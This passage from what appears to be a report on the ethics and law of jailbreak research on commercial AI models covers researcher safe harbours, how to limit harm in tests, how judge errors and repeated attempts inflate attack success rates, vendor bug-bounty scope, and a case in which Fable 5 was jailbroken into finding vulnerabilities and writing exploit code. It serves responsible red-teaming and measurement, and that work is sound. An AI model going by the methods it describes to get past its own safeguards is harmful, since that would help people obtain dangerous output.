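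The second statute is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Section 1201 forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and a vendor might argue that its safeguards are such measures. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. Researchers asked for one covering work on bias in generative AI, and supporters wanted it to include safety testing more broadly. The Librarian refused in October 2024 on the advice of the Copyright Office, which had concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from the vendors' control of their platforms rather than from section 1201. That reasoning is mildly reassuring about copyright claims, but testers still have no explicit protection. The next regular round is due in 2027.

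Some content is illegal to generate whatever the purpose. Longpre and colleagues warn that this is a particular danger with systems that produce images or video, and that a vendor's promise not to sue offers no protection from prosecution. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they report child sexual abuse material to the authorities. A team whose requests touch on that subject needs legal advice before sending any.

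Since 2023, Belgian law has allowed security researchers to look for vulnerabilities without the owner's consent if they have no intent to harm, do no more than is necessary, promptly report what they find to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre, and don't publish without the centre's agreement. Researchers therefore don't depend on the vendor's goodwill, although the state gains a say over publication. However, a jailbreak may not count as a vulnerability under these rules, which were written for ordinary computer systems.

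### A legal and a technical safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues proposed that vendors make two voluntary commitments. Under the *legal safe harbour*, the vendor would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. It would treat their work as authorised under the anti-hacking law, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any terms of use that would prohibit the work. If someone else sued the researchers, the vendor would make it known that they had acted in good faith.

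A researcher who is protected from lawsuits can still lose their account, so the team added a *technical safe harbour*. The vendor would make reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, offer a transparent appeal, and reinstate researchers it had wrongly suspended. The vendor would also promise not to restrict research merely because the results might be bad for the company.

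In return, researchers would test only the systems in scope, avoid disrupting the service or harming its users, and leave other people's data alone. They would promptly report what they found and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

The technical safe harbour is harder to run, because somebody has to decide who counts as a researcher. Universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance and give them access through the organisation's own keys, so that the vendor could trace any misuse to the organisation that approved them. This would spare vendors much of the work, but would achieve little if they chose only a few friendly partners. The alternative is to review suspensions afterwards, with published criteria and outcomes. This requires less preparation and suits people without an institution, but the researcher's work stops while the appeal is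 pending.

### What vendors have changed since

After reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues welcomed this but found the scope somewhat ambiguous, and the later ban on unsolicited safety testing makes it harder to know whether academics are protected. A researcher who plans to rely on the safe harbour should ask OpenAI in writing whether it covers their study.

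Elsewhere, vendors have mostly opened their own programmes. Anthropic pays accepted participants for universal jailbreaks that get past its classifiers on biological questions, and it has a separate programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. These programmes permit testing by people who fit the scope and accept the conditions, but they don't help someone who wants to measure how readily a model writes fraudulent letters and then publish the results.

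Longpre and colleagues criticised a clause that lets the vendor make the final decision about who is acting in good faith. A version of Anthropic's disclosure policy on HackerOne reserves "final and sole discretion" to the company, though it says it will generally presume good faith in people who follow its rules. For Longpre and colleagues, the most important condition of a legal safe harbour was that the company should not make this judgment alone. That seems right, because a promise that the vendor can interpret as it likes gives little protection to a researcher whose findings embarrass it. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation as of February 2025.

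The most developed attempt to fill the gap is the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which HackerOne (2026) launched on 20 January as a standard text for its customers to adopt. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, adopters promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorised work. HackerOne's guide lists attempts to bypass a model's safety measures among the covered activities. The guide also addresses the problem of sole discretion. The organisation and the researcher should try to agree on what counts as good faith, falling back on common best practice if they can't, and the organisation can't withdraw the protection retroactively.

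HackerOne's safe harbour covers only systems that the adopter owns or controls, and it explicitly does not bind third parties. Suppose an airline adopts it for a customer-service chatbot built on a commercial model. The airline can authorise tests of its own chatbot, but it cannot give permission on behalf of the model's supplier, which may still object if the tester's prompts also trigger its safeguards.

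It isn't clear that any major AI developer has adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbour. Neither Help Net Security nor CyberScoop named an adopter when they reported the launch. CyberScoop wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control of their own research programmes, and neither company answered its request for comment. A developer with a programme on HackerOne may not have adopted the safe harbour, because customers have to switch it on separately. Programmes that do so display a badge, which a tester can look for before starting. The badge doesn't change which systems are in scope, so the tester has to check that as well.

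### Whether breaking the terms is wrong in itself

Many people feel that it is wrong for researchers to agree to a contract and then deliberately break it, however useful the results. The researchers gave their word, other customers follow the same rules, and the vendor's staff may spend time investigating an account that turns out to be harmless.

Suppose two people each send the same 200 forbidden requests to a model without permission. One uses an account in her own name, stores the answers securely and sends the vendor her results. The other plans to use the answers to defraud pensioners. Both have broken the same term of use, but hardly anyone would think their conduct similar. So most of what makes unauthorised jailbreaking wrong must be its purpose and consequences.

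The agreement is also weaker than an ordinary promise. Customers can't negotiate it, and a vendor that forbids all uninvited safety tests is using its terms partly to control who can check its claims. Vendors don't treat jailbreaking as wrong in every case, since they permit it when they have approved the tester. Google also allows exceptions where the public benefit is large enough, though Google decides when that is.

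Breaching a vendor's terms seems to be a real reason against a study, but one that a good enough purpose can outweigh. If open-weight models would answer the research question equally well, the purpose doesn't justify a breach and the team should keep to the terms. A breach is more serious if the tester deceives the vendor, for example by inventing an identity or opening new accounts after a ban, or if the team didn't seek permission it could reasonably have obtained.

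Researchers should usually ask the vendor for permission before testing, but there are two decent reasons not to. A vendor that knows which account belongs to the testers could treat it differently, and the results would no longer describe what an ordinary customer gets. Permission may also come with a confidentiality agreement that prevents publication. A researcher who goes ahead without permission for either reason should record that reason at the time, since it will be much less convincing if it first appears in the ethics statement.

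The Menlo Report asks researchers who break a rule to accept the consequences. That is reasonable when they would lose only their own account, but they can't accept a ban on behalf of colleagues who never agreed to the risk. This is another reason to warn everyone who shares the organisation's access.

### When malicious users claim to be researchers

Vendors have a serious objection to broad protection. Anyone can claim to be a researcher, including a person seeking help with a weapon. If that claim were enough to keep an account open, attackers would soon make it routinely.

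Longpre and colleagues reply that protection should depend on what people do, judged afterwards. They draw on an earlier proposal for social media research by Abdo and colleagues, which protects researchers only if they followed the rules and can later justify their conduct in court. Someone who never reported the jailbreak, or who used the answers to hurt people, would fail that test even if they had called themselves a researcher, so malicious users would face the same legal threat as before.

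This reply is convincing for lawsuits, because a vendor decides whether to sue after the event, when it can see whether the tester reported the flaw and what happened to the answers. It is less convincing for suspensions, because the vendor's monitoring staff have to act while the requests are still arriving, before there is any report to judge. A later finding of bad faith would not take back dangerous instructions that the model had already given. Vendors therefore have good grounds to keep the power to suspend an account at once, at least for the most dangerous subjects. They have much weaker grounds for refusing to give reasons, or for denying a quick and independent review to a researcher who can produce a protocol and show that they reported the flaw promptly.

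## Limits on the experiment and on what its numbers show

Limiting harm from the test itself is mostly up to the researchers, because a vendor can suspend their account but can't take back what the model has already written. They do this largely before the first prompt, by deciding what to ask for, who will read the answers and when to stop.

### Choosing the forbidden requests

Researchers can avoid much of the danger by asking for things that would do little damage if the model supplied them. A study of whether rewording a request gets it past refusal training may work as well with a threatening letter to an invented neighbour as with a question about nerve agents. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) tested three commercial models with five requests. One was for a fake academic abstract, but another was for a program to flood a website with traffic.

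A more thorough substitute is to forbid something harmless. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design by Nikolić and colleagues, who got models to refuse easily checked questions in subjects such as biology and mathematics, then tested whether a jailbreak recovered the correct answers, so nobody obtained anything dangerous. Huang and colleagues object that such questions may not represent real malicious requests. With a closed model, an outsider can also use the system prompt to tell the model to refuse algebra, but getting past that instruction doesn't test the vendor's own refusal training or its weapons classifier. Harmless proxies are therefore good for comparing attacks but poor for judging how much protection a vendor provides.

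A request softened for safety must still break the vendor's rules. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 "harmful" requests that Chu and colleagues had based on vendors' usage policies. Without any attack, 31% to 52% of the requests succeeded, depending on the model, and many seemed to break no policy. One was about the paid subscription model of adult websites. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues thought that one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A team that softens its requests can easily end up with the same problem. It should match each request to a clause in the policy and first send it without an attack to see whether the model refuses.

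Some conclusions require tests on a dangerous subject. The team can then cap the length of the answers so that the model begins to comply but doesn't finish. The team also shouldn't check whether the instructions would work. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, models often gave novices wrong genetic sequences, and an expert who corrects such errors produces something more dangerous than the original answer. With these limits, the team can report that the safeguard failed but not that the model gave useful help. Researchers who need to show that the help was useful should work with the vendor or a government institute that has the specialists and secure facilities.

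### Storing the answers and protecting the people who read them

Owiredu-Ashley kept the models' answers in secured logs and reports that nobody distributed them or used them for a real attack. The same paper lists conversation logs among the materials it releases, so it isn't clear how much stayed private. A team should settle this in advance by naming the few people with access, encrypting the files, keeping them off shared drives and setting a deletion date.

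Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers often can't correct a badly constructed success rate afterwards unless they logged the experiment in fine detail, which is a reason not to delete everything quickly. A reasonable compromise is to keep the verdict, date and settings for every attempt, and to delete the full text of the most dangerous answers once the vendor has confirmed the finding and the paper has been through review.

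An automatic judge that runs on another company's servers can spread the material further and get another of the team's accounts suspended. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that submitting harmful queries for judgment often led to suspensions. Running an open-weight judge on the team's own computer avoids both problems.

That study relied on 6,642 human labels, of which 4,272 came through Labelbox, a data-labelling company. Labellers had to pass a ten-question quiz, and the researchers reviewed 90 of their assignments. The main text describes this quality control but doesn't mention any protection for the labellers, such as warnings or limits on exposure, though the team may have provided it. Informed consent requires a warning and the right to stop. Labellers should also be able to skip an answer without losing pay, and should work in short sessions. Researchers can also give them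 less to read, because a random sample is usually enough to measure how often an automatic judge is wrong.

Owiredu-Ashley states that his study needed no ethics-board review because its only subjects were commercial interfaces. That seems reasonable for a study in which models did all the scoring, but a team that hires people to read the answers shouldn't assume that it needs no review either.

### Material that is illegal to possess

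In their work on the FLARE-AI reporting system, Longpre and colleagues warn that, besides the legal danger of generating child sexual abuse material, possessing it as evidence or submitting it with a report may be illegal, whether the material is real or synthetic.

A team shouldn't ask a model for child sexual abuse material, even to show that the safeguard fails. A team that reuses an existing list of requests needs to check it first, since standard benchmarks may include the subject. The MLCommons benchmark, for example, has a category for child sexual exploitation. If a model produces such material unexpectedly, the team should stop, make no copies, get legal advice and ask the relevant authority how to report it. The team can't rely on the vendor's form for instructions, since only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this material among the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and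 colleagues surveyed. FLARE-AI asks about it at the start and directs people to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the report.

### Other people's accounts and a rule for stopping

Testers should use only their own or their organisation's accounts. Testing through an airline's chatbot, for instance, makes the airline pay for the traffic and may lead the model's supplier to act against the airline. If a model writes a phishing email, nobody should send it, even to a consenting colleague whose inbox someone else might read. Requests about privacy or harassment should use invented people. If the model can browse the web or send messages, the team should switch these tools off or connect them to a closed test environment, because otherwise a successful jailbreak could affect a stranger.

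When to stop depends on what the team wants to show. Chouldechova and colleagues note that attacking a system can serve as an "existence proof" that a failure is possible. This needs no success rate, so one confirmed success is enough. Owiredu-Ashley ended each conversation once the judges agreed that the model had complied, or after ten rounds. Because automatic judges raise false alarms, a person should read the first answer the judge flags, and the team should continue only if the model had not complied.

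To measure a jailbreak's success rate, a team has to set the number of requests and attempts beforehand and complete them all. If it stops when the number of successes looks alarming, the measured rate will tend to be too high. But if a finding is so serious that the vendor should hear of it at once, the team can stop early, report the incomplete count and explain why it stopped.

### Why a misleading rate is an ethical fault

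A team can follow all these rules and still publish a success rate that is twice the true one. The vendor may then lose customers over an exaggerated weakness, and a hospital may choose a less safe product because that product did better in the published results. A rate that is too low falsely reassures users. In both cases the experiment has produced dangerous text, and perhaps a method that others can use, without any reliable knowledge to justify the risk.

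Failing to check for the most common errors is closer to negligence than to bad luck, because they are well known and fairly easy to check for. Checking matters because a table that names companies can damage those companies, and outsiders may be unable to repeat the test if the product has changed since. Still, honest mistakes are normal in science, and it would be harsh to call every one of them unethical.

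### How repeated attempts raise the rate

The attack success rate (ASR) usually counts a request as a success if any one of its attempts gets through. Suppose that every attempt has the same chance p of success and that attempts are independent. A request then withstands K attempts with probability (1 − p)^K, so the expected rate is

expected ASR = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. For the same model, the expected success rate is 2% if researchers make only one attempt or average over all of them. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, found both the averaged and the at-least-once definitions in the literature. Both are legitimate, but comparing 64% from one paper with 2% from another is misleading if the papers use different definitions.

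Luo and Han sent 100 forbidden requests to six models with no attack applied. The average success rate was 22.67% with five attempts per request and 36.83% with 80. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rate rose only from 5% to 9%. If every request had the same chance of success, a rate of 5% after five attempts would imply about 56% after 80. The model probably refuses some requests almost every time and answers a few readily, so further attempts mostly succeed on requests that have already succeeded. A team therefore can't use the formula to convert another paper's rate to its own number of attempts, and has to run both methods with the same number.

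Repeated attempts alone may also explain part of a jailbreak's apparent success. Chouldechova and colleagues took the plain requests from Chu and colleagues' study and sent each one 50 times to one version of Llama 2, with the randomness of its answers turned up. Of these requests, 83% succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had scored 88% on that model. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but researchers who claim a new danger should show that their method works better than repeating the plain request.

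### When the judge is wrong

Let a be the true success rate, r the share of real successes that the judge catches (its recall), and f the share of failures that it wrongly passes as successes. The expected measured rate is then

measured rate = r × a + f × (1 − a)

If a jailbreak succeeds in 100 of 1,000 answers, a judge that catches 90% of real successes and wrongly passes 10% of failures will flag 90 successes and 90 failures. The team then reports a success rate of 18%, nearly twice the true rate of 10%, although the judge was right about 90% of the answers. The judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are real successes, is only 50%.

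Repeated attempts make this worse. If a model always refuses, and a judge independently mistakes 10% of the refusals for successes, the team would expect to report a success rate above 99% after 50 attempts per request. This is an extreme case because real judges' mistakes aren't independent, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* documents a milder version. In one comparison, an attack that collects a very large number of answers looked best but ranked worst after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

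Automatic judges can also miss real successes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared such judges with human majority votes on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task identified 97.4% of the real successes, and 83.5% of the answers it flagged were correct. Three general-purpose language models identified between 6% and 65% of the real successes. Adding harmless framing around unchanged harmful text reversed these three models' verdicts in 57% to 100% of cases.

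*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that four automatic judges did little better than chance on answers from four open-weight models. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed on the wrong verdict. However, people labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to classify. The finding is therefore about difficult cases, and applying it to all answers would exaggerate the judges' errors.

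Huang and colleagues developed JailMeter, released in July 2026, to handle answers that surround the relevant content with distracting material. It splits an answer into short pieces and extracts those relevant to the original question. Two further checks score the extract for relevance and conciseness, and the system revises it until the score stops improving. A final step determines whether the revised extract shows an understanding of the question and answers it completely.

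The team tested JailMeter on 330 answers that people had labelled, after removing obvious refusals. About 22% were real successes. The published precision and recall figures make it possible to work out what rate each judge would have reported for the same answers:

| Judge | Accuracy | Real successes caught | Rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal keywords, then the safety classifier Llama Guard | 77.9% | 0% | 0% |
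| Language-model judge from the HarmBench benchmark | 79.7% | 80.8% | 34% |
| Judge from Chu and colleagues' benchmark | 29.1% | 98.6% | 92% |
| JailMeter | 97.3% | 94.5% | 22% |

The first row shows why accuracy alone isn't enough. That judge found none of the successes but was still right 78% of the time, because 78% of the answers were failures.

This is strong evidence that the choice of judge can decide the result, but weaker evidence that everyone should adopt JailMeter. Huang and colleagues created the tool, the test set and the definition of success, and all 330 answers came from one model, GPT-4o mini. Their definition is also stricter than some others because it requires a complete answer. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted partial compliance as harmful and ignored whether the content was correct. A judge's accuracy depends on the definition of success, so a paper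 has to state the one it used.

A small human check can make the estimated success rate much more accurate. Suppose an automated judge flags 40 of 100 answers as successful jailbreaks. People read all 40 and confirm 30. They then read a random 30 of the other 60 and find one success that the judge missed, which suggests about two among the 60. The team's best estimate of the success rate is then 32%, and people read only 70 answers to get it.

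### Small samples

Even a perfect judge leaves uncertainty, because the requests are only a sample of those the team could have sent. For a rate p measured on n independent requests, the approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 80 successes in 100 requests, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or about 8 points, so the interval runs from 72% to 88%. Halving the margin would take 400 requests, and the extra 300 might produce about 240 more harmful answers. The added precision isn't always worth producing them, so a team should decide before it starts how much precision its conclusion needs.

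Owiredu-Ashley's study had only five conversations per model. Claude Opus 4.6 gave way in two, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in one each, which he reports as 40%, 20% and 20%. The formula above is unreliable for such small numbers, but a standard exact method gives intervals of roughly 5% to 85% for the first and 1% to 72% for the others. The attacking model also refused to write three of the prompts meant for Gemini, so Gemini faced fewer attacks. Owiredu-Ashley states these limits clearly and warns against treating the figures as stable properties of the models. But readers tend to repeat percentages without their caveats, and counts such as "two of five" would have been harder to misread.

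### Comparing vendors and methods

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison of success rates meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the rates to estimate comparable quantities. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would not meet this condition. The second, measurement validity, requires each rate to accurately measure the quantity it is supposed to estimate.

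They found that published work breaks the first condition. Yangsibo Huang's team reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for an established one, but the new method had 392 attempts at each request and the older one had a single attempt. With 392 independent attempts, even a 1% chance of success each time would produce at least one success on about 98% of requests. These figures therefore don't show that the new method is better, although it may be.

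The same paper gives an example of how a judge can break the second condition. Two systems each have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers. For the first system, it correctly identifies 76% of successes but also counts 16% of failures as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. For the second, those figures are 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. A reader would conclude that the second system is much less safe, though the entire difference comes from the judge's errors.

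*Into the Gray Zone* (2026) also found that automatic judges overstated jailbreak success on commercial models, by 25 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared with human raters. Relying on the judges alone would have made GPT-5 look ten points worse relative to Claude than the human ratings did. Using the same judge for every vendor is therefore not enough for a fair comparison, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each product and attack method.

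These conditions apply to comparisons, not to proof that a failure occurred. A small team that can't check its judge for every vendor can still publish the failures it has confirmed and leave out the ranking. A vendor could nevertheless use the conditions to dismiss any outside study as imperfect. The Chouldechova team itself works at Microsoft, which sells AI products and might welcome reasons to distrust unfavorable results, but the team's arithmetic holds regardless of who did it.

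### Silent updates and different versions of a product

*A Coin Flip for Safety* left out closed models partly because vendors often update or withdraw them without notice. If a vendor changes its product halfway through a study, the results average two products. Testing one vendor in March and another in April may also compare safeguards at different stages. Where the vendor offers a dated version of the model, researchers should use it, though the filters around it may still change. They can also alternate between vendors during testing and repeat a few fixed requests at the beginning and end. A marked change in the answers suggests an update, but an update could also leave them unchanged.

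Account suspensions can also distort the results. If a vendor closes the account when the tester reaches the weapons questions, the answers collected so far come from milder subjects and don't represent the full list.

How the tester reached the model also matters. A tester who works directly through the programming interface writes the system prompt and chooses many of the settings. The consumer product comes with the vendor's instructions and may have different filters, memory or web search. Some products pass certain requests to another model, as Fable 5 does with cybersecurity work. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, the version, the access route and the user's location, which affects the applicable law. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes and is available on Anthropic's website, through its programming interface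 and inside other companies' products.

A jailbreak's success rate can depend as much on the model's settings as on whether testers use the programming interface or the public website. Luo and Han switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning to test them under the same conditions. That made sense for their comparison, but the rates may not apply to customers who leave reasoning on. Likewise, a team that tested only the programming interface can't claim to know how often jailbreaks work on the public website.

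### What a fair report states

A reader needs the following to interpret a success rate:

- **Product:** the model, version and mode, and whether the team used the website, the programming interface or another company's product.
- **Dates:** the first and last request to each product, with any suspension or visible change in between.
- **Settings:** the system prompt or a description of it, the randomness setting, the limit on answer length, and whether reasoning and tools were on.
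- **Requests:** how many there were, which rule each one broke, and how often the model answered them without an attack.
- **Attempts:** how many each request received, and whether one success was enough to count it as broken.
- **Judge error:** the definition of success, and the judge's precision and recall on human-labelled answers from each product.
- **Uncertainty:** the counts behind every percentage, the interval, and the rate before and after correction for the judge's mistakes.

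For the hypothetical study with 100 answers, a fair summary might be: "We sent 100 requests through the programming interface from 3 to 6 March, with one attempt per request. The automatic judge flagged 40 of the 100 answers. After human checks, we estimate a success rate of 32%." This is less striking than reporting only the 40%, but customers can use it and the vendor can check it.

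## Which jailbreaks vendors accept as reportable flaws

Vendors don't always count a confirmed jailbreak as a flaw. Most AI companies that take security reports either exclude jailbreaks or don't mention them, and the main exceptions cover biological weapons and cyberattacks.

### What 264 vendors accept

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied how 264 companies that sell AI products handle reports from outsiders. They took the companies from lists kept by Gartner, a market-research firm, and looked for each one's disclosure policy on bounty platforms, through search engines and on the company's own site. They found no reporting channel for 96 companies (36%), not even an email address for security reports. In their policies, 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI risks. Among companies that build their own models, about half mentioned AI and 8%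 lacked a channel.

The team then counted how often the policies put each kind of AI flaw in or out of scope:

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (stealing or copying the model itself) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions in material the model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
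| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 1 | 6 |

At most 11 of the 264 companies took any position on jailbreaks. If two of the eight policies that excluded jailbreaks had included them, the share in scope would have risen from 27% to 45%. The share also gives a small company the same weight as Google, and the policies date from August 2025 or earlier, with companies revising them quickly. The 27% figure therefore isn't much use as an estimate, but the contrast with model extraction is too large for one or two borderline policies to explain.

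A vendor may accept reports of AI flaws even if its policy doesn't mention AI. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had no AI terms in its policy but fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection.

Vendors were most willing to accept flaws that their policies described as damage to a system, such as a breach of another customer's data. Policies put these flaws in scope 91% of the time. Model extraction also threatens the vendor directly, because it steals the vendor's property, while a jailbreak mostly threatens other people. If a jailbreak also makes an AI agent open someone else's files, researchers should lead their report with the file access, because many more programmes will then accept it.

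### The reasons vendors give

Piao and colleagues also collected the reasons companies gave for excluding AI flaws of all kinds. Eight companies cited a lack of demonstrated impact and seven said the behaviour was expected. Five said such flaws were hard to reproduce, four accepted the risk as low, and two said they couldn't patch them. On jailbreaks, Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully preventing it may be infeasible.

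Google's point that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session comes from ordinary software security, where a flaw usually matters because one person can use it to reach another person's data or computer. A jailbreak doesn't do that, but if the answer helps someone make a weapon, the victims are people who have no session with the product. Google's point is a good reason for the team that protects customer accounts to send the report elsewhere, but it doesn't explain why nobody else at the company should want it.

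Piao and colleagues offer a better defence of the vendors. They argue that nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting an abusive letter, so the demand that AI companies prevent such uses is new. This seems persuasive for mildly offensive text, but less so when a company trains its model to refuse certain requests and advertises how well the refusals hold, because a jailbreak then defeats a feature of the product.

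Jailbreaks are hard to reproduce because a model may refuse a prompt that it answered a few days earlier. Vendors can allow for this by requiring a minimum success rate. OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March that accepts reports of attacks in which hidden text takes over a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. A similar threshold would work for jailbreaks, and a team that has measured a success rate over a fixed number of attempts already has the figure it needs.

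Calling the behaviour "expected" is reasonable when the result is harmless, such as OpenAI's examples of a model using rude language or returning information that anyone could find with a search engine. That reasoning doesn't apply when the vendor's own usage policy forbids the answer.

### What the large developers accept now

OpenAI's new bounty excludes general jailbreaks. OpenAI may still pay, case by case, for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A jailbreak might qualify if the researchers can identify a specific filter that failed and explain how to repair it.

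Since July 2025, OpenAI has run separate biology campaigns that researchers must apply to join. The first, *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), invited them to find one prompt that would defeat ten levels of chemical and biological challenges in ChatGPT agent. A later campaign, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, reduced the challenge to five biology questions. The prompt had to work from a new conversation without triggering moderation, and the first complete success would earn $25,000. On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) made the series an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward.

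Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays for universal jailbreaks that get detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Accepted participants receive the questions and free access to a version of the model for testing. The company's public security bounty excludes jailbreaks, but its page gives an email address for reporting them.

| Channel | Jailbreaks it takes | Top reward | Who can use it |
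|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | None in general, with case-by-case exceptions | Discretionary for the exceptions | Anyone may apply |
| OpenAI, biology programme | Universal, on biology | $50,000 | Accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic, model safety programme | Universal, on biology | $35,000 | Accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement |
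| Anthropic, public form | Universal, on biology | None stated | Anyone |
| Anthropic, cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Unpaid | Anyone |
| Google, buttons inside the product | Single bad answers | None | Any user |
| SpaceXAI, safety email address | Model problems excluded from its bounty | None stated | Anyone |

Anyone can submit a universal jailbreak for biological threats to Anthropic through a form linked from its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore go too far, in Anthropic's case, when they write that researchers outside the bounty programmes have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons directly to developers. But the form doesn't cover the other three kinds of weapon, and Anthropic doesn't promise on the page to reply.

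They also tried Google's tools for reporting a bad answer. A user can press a thumbs-down button and choose a label such as "Offensive/Unsafe", but gets no acknowledgement and can't track the report. Another form lets users report content that is illegal in their country, with a warning that Google may take no action. Neither tool has a place to describe the jailbreak method, so a researcher with a universal jailbreak could only send Google examples of what it produced.

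Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Meta also excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme. Piao and colleagues still place Google and Meta among the nine companies most supportive of AI reports, because both explain clearly which other AI flaws they want reported. SpaceXAI directs people to a safety address, but Barton-Cooper got only an automated reply from it.

Payments give a rough idea of what vendors value. OpenAI pays well for universal biological jailbreaks and, with rare exceptions, nothing for other jailbreaks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026), OpenAI's ordinary security programme now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical vulnerabilities. The basic reward for a critical vulnerability in a core product is at most $30,000, which is less than OpenAI offers for a universal biological jailbreak.

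### The jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline

The one major programme that accepts jailbreak reports from anyone and lets them publish came out of a dispute with the US government. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's account. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The government learned of their report and placed export controls on both models on 12 June.

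The order required Anthropic to block foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using the models. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic disputes that the jailbreak was serious. It found that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including its small model Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic concluded that the technique had given access only to "routine defensive cybersecurity work".

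Anthropic says its filters had blocked such work because it sets the classifiers to stop many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A *minor* jailbreak gets the model to answer a request that was blocked only because of this margin. A *narrow harmful* one produces a specific dangerous behaviour, and a *universal* one unlocks a whole class of such behaviours. Anthropic placed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June in the minor category.

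This account is plausible, but the claim that weaker models could do the same work is Anthropic's own. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extremely strong, but Anthropic doesn't cite the center for the comparison with weaker models. Anthropic had also added a new classifier by the time the government lifted the controls, so lifting them doesn't necessarily mean the government accepted Anthropic's view of the original jailbreak.

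When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks of the model. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, participants don't sign a confidentiality agreement, may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other vendors. Participants in Anthropic's biology programme need the company's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. This difference is odd if the seriousness of the harm decides how open a programme should be.

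### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic argued that the government had no agreed standard for deciding when a jailbreak called for action. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began to draft one. An early version, which Anthropic published after Fable 5's return, sorts cyber jailbreaks into five levels from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The grader scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores:

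| Axis | What it measures | How the scoring works |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | The top score, 4, requires expert-level output or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused. A zero ends the grading at CJS-0. |
| Breadth | How many distinct tasks or targets the technique works on | A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero. |
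| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | The score is higher when the model does more of the work. |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | A public technique gets the full score. One that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. |

The total sets a minimum level, which graders may raise if, for instance, no fix is likely soon or the jailbreak can be combined with others.

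Capability gain is close to "marginal harm", the term used in attack papers, and it depends on the date. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it then, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

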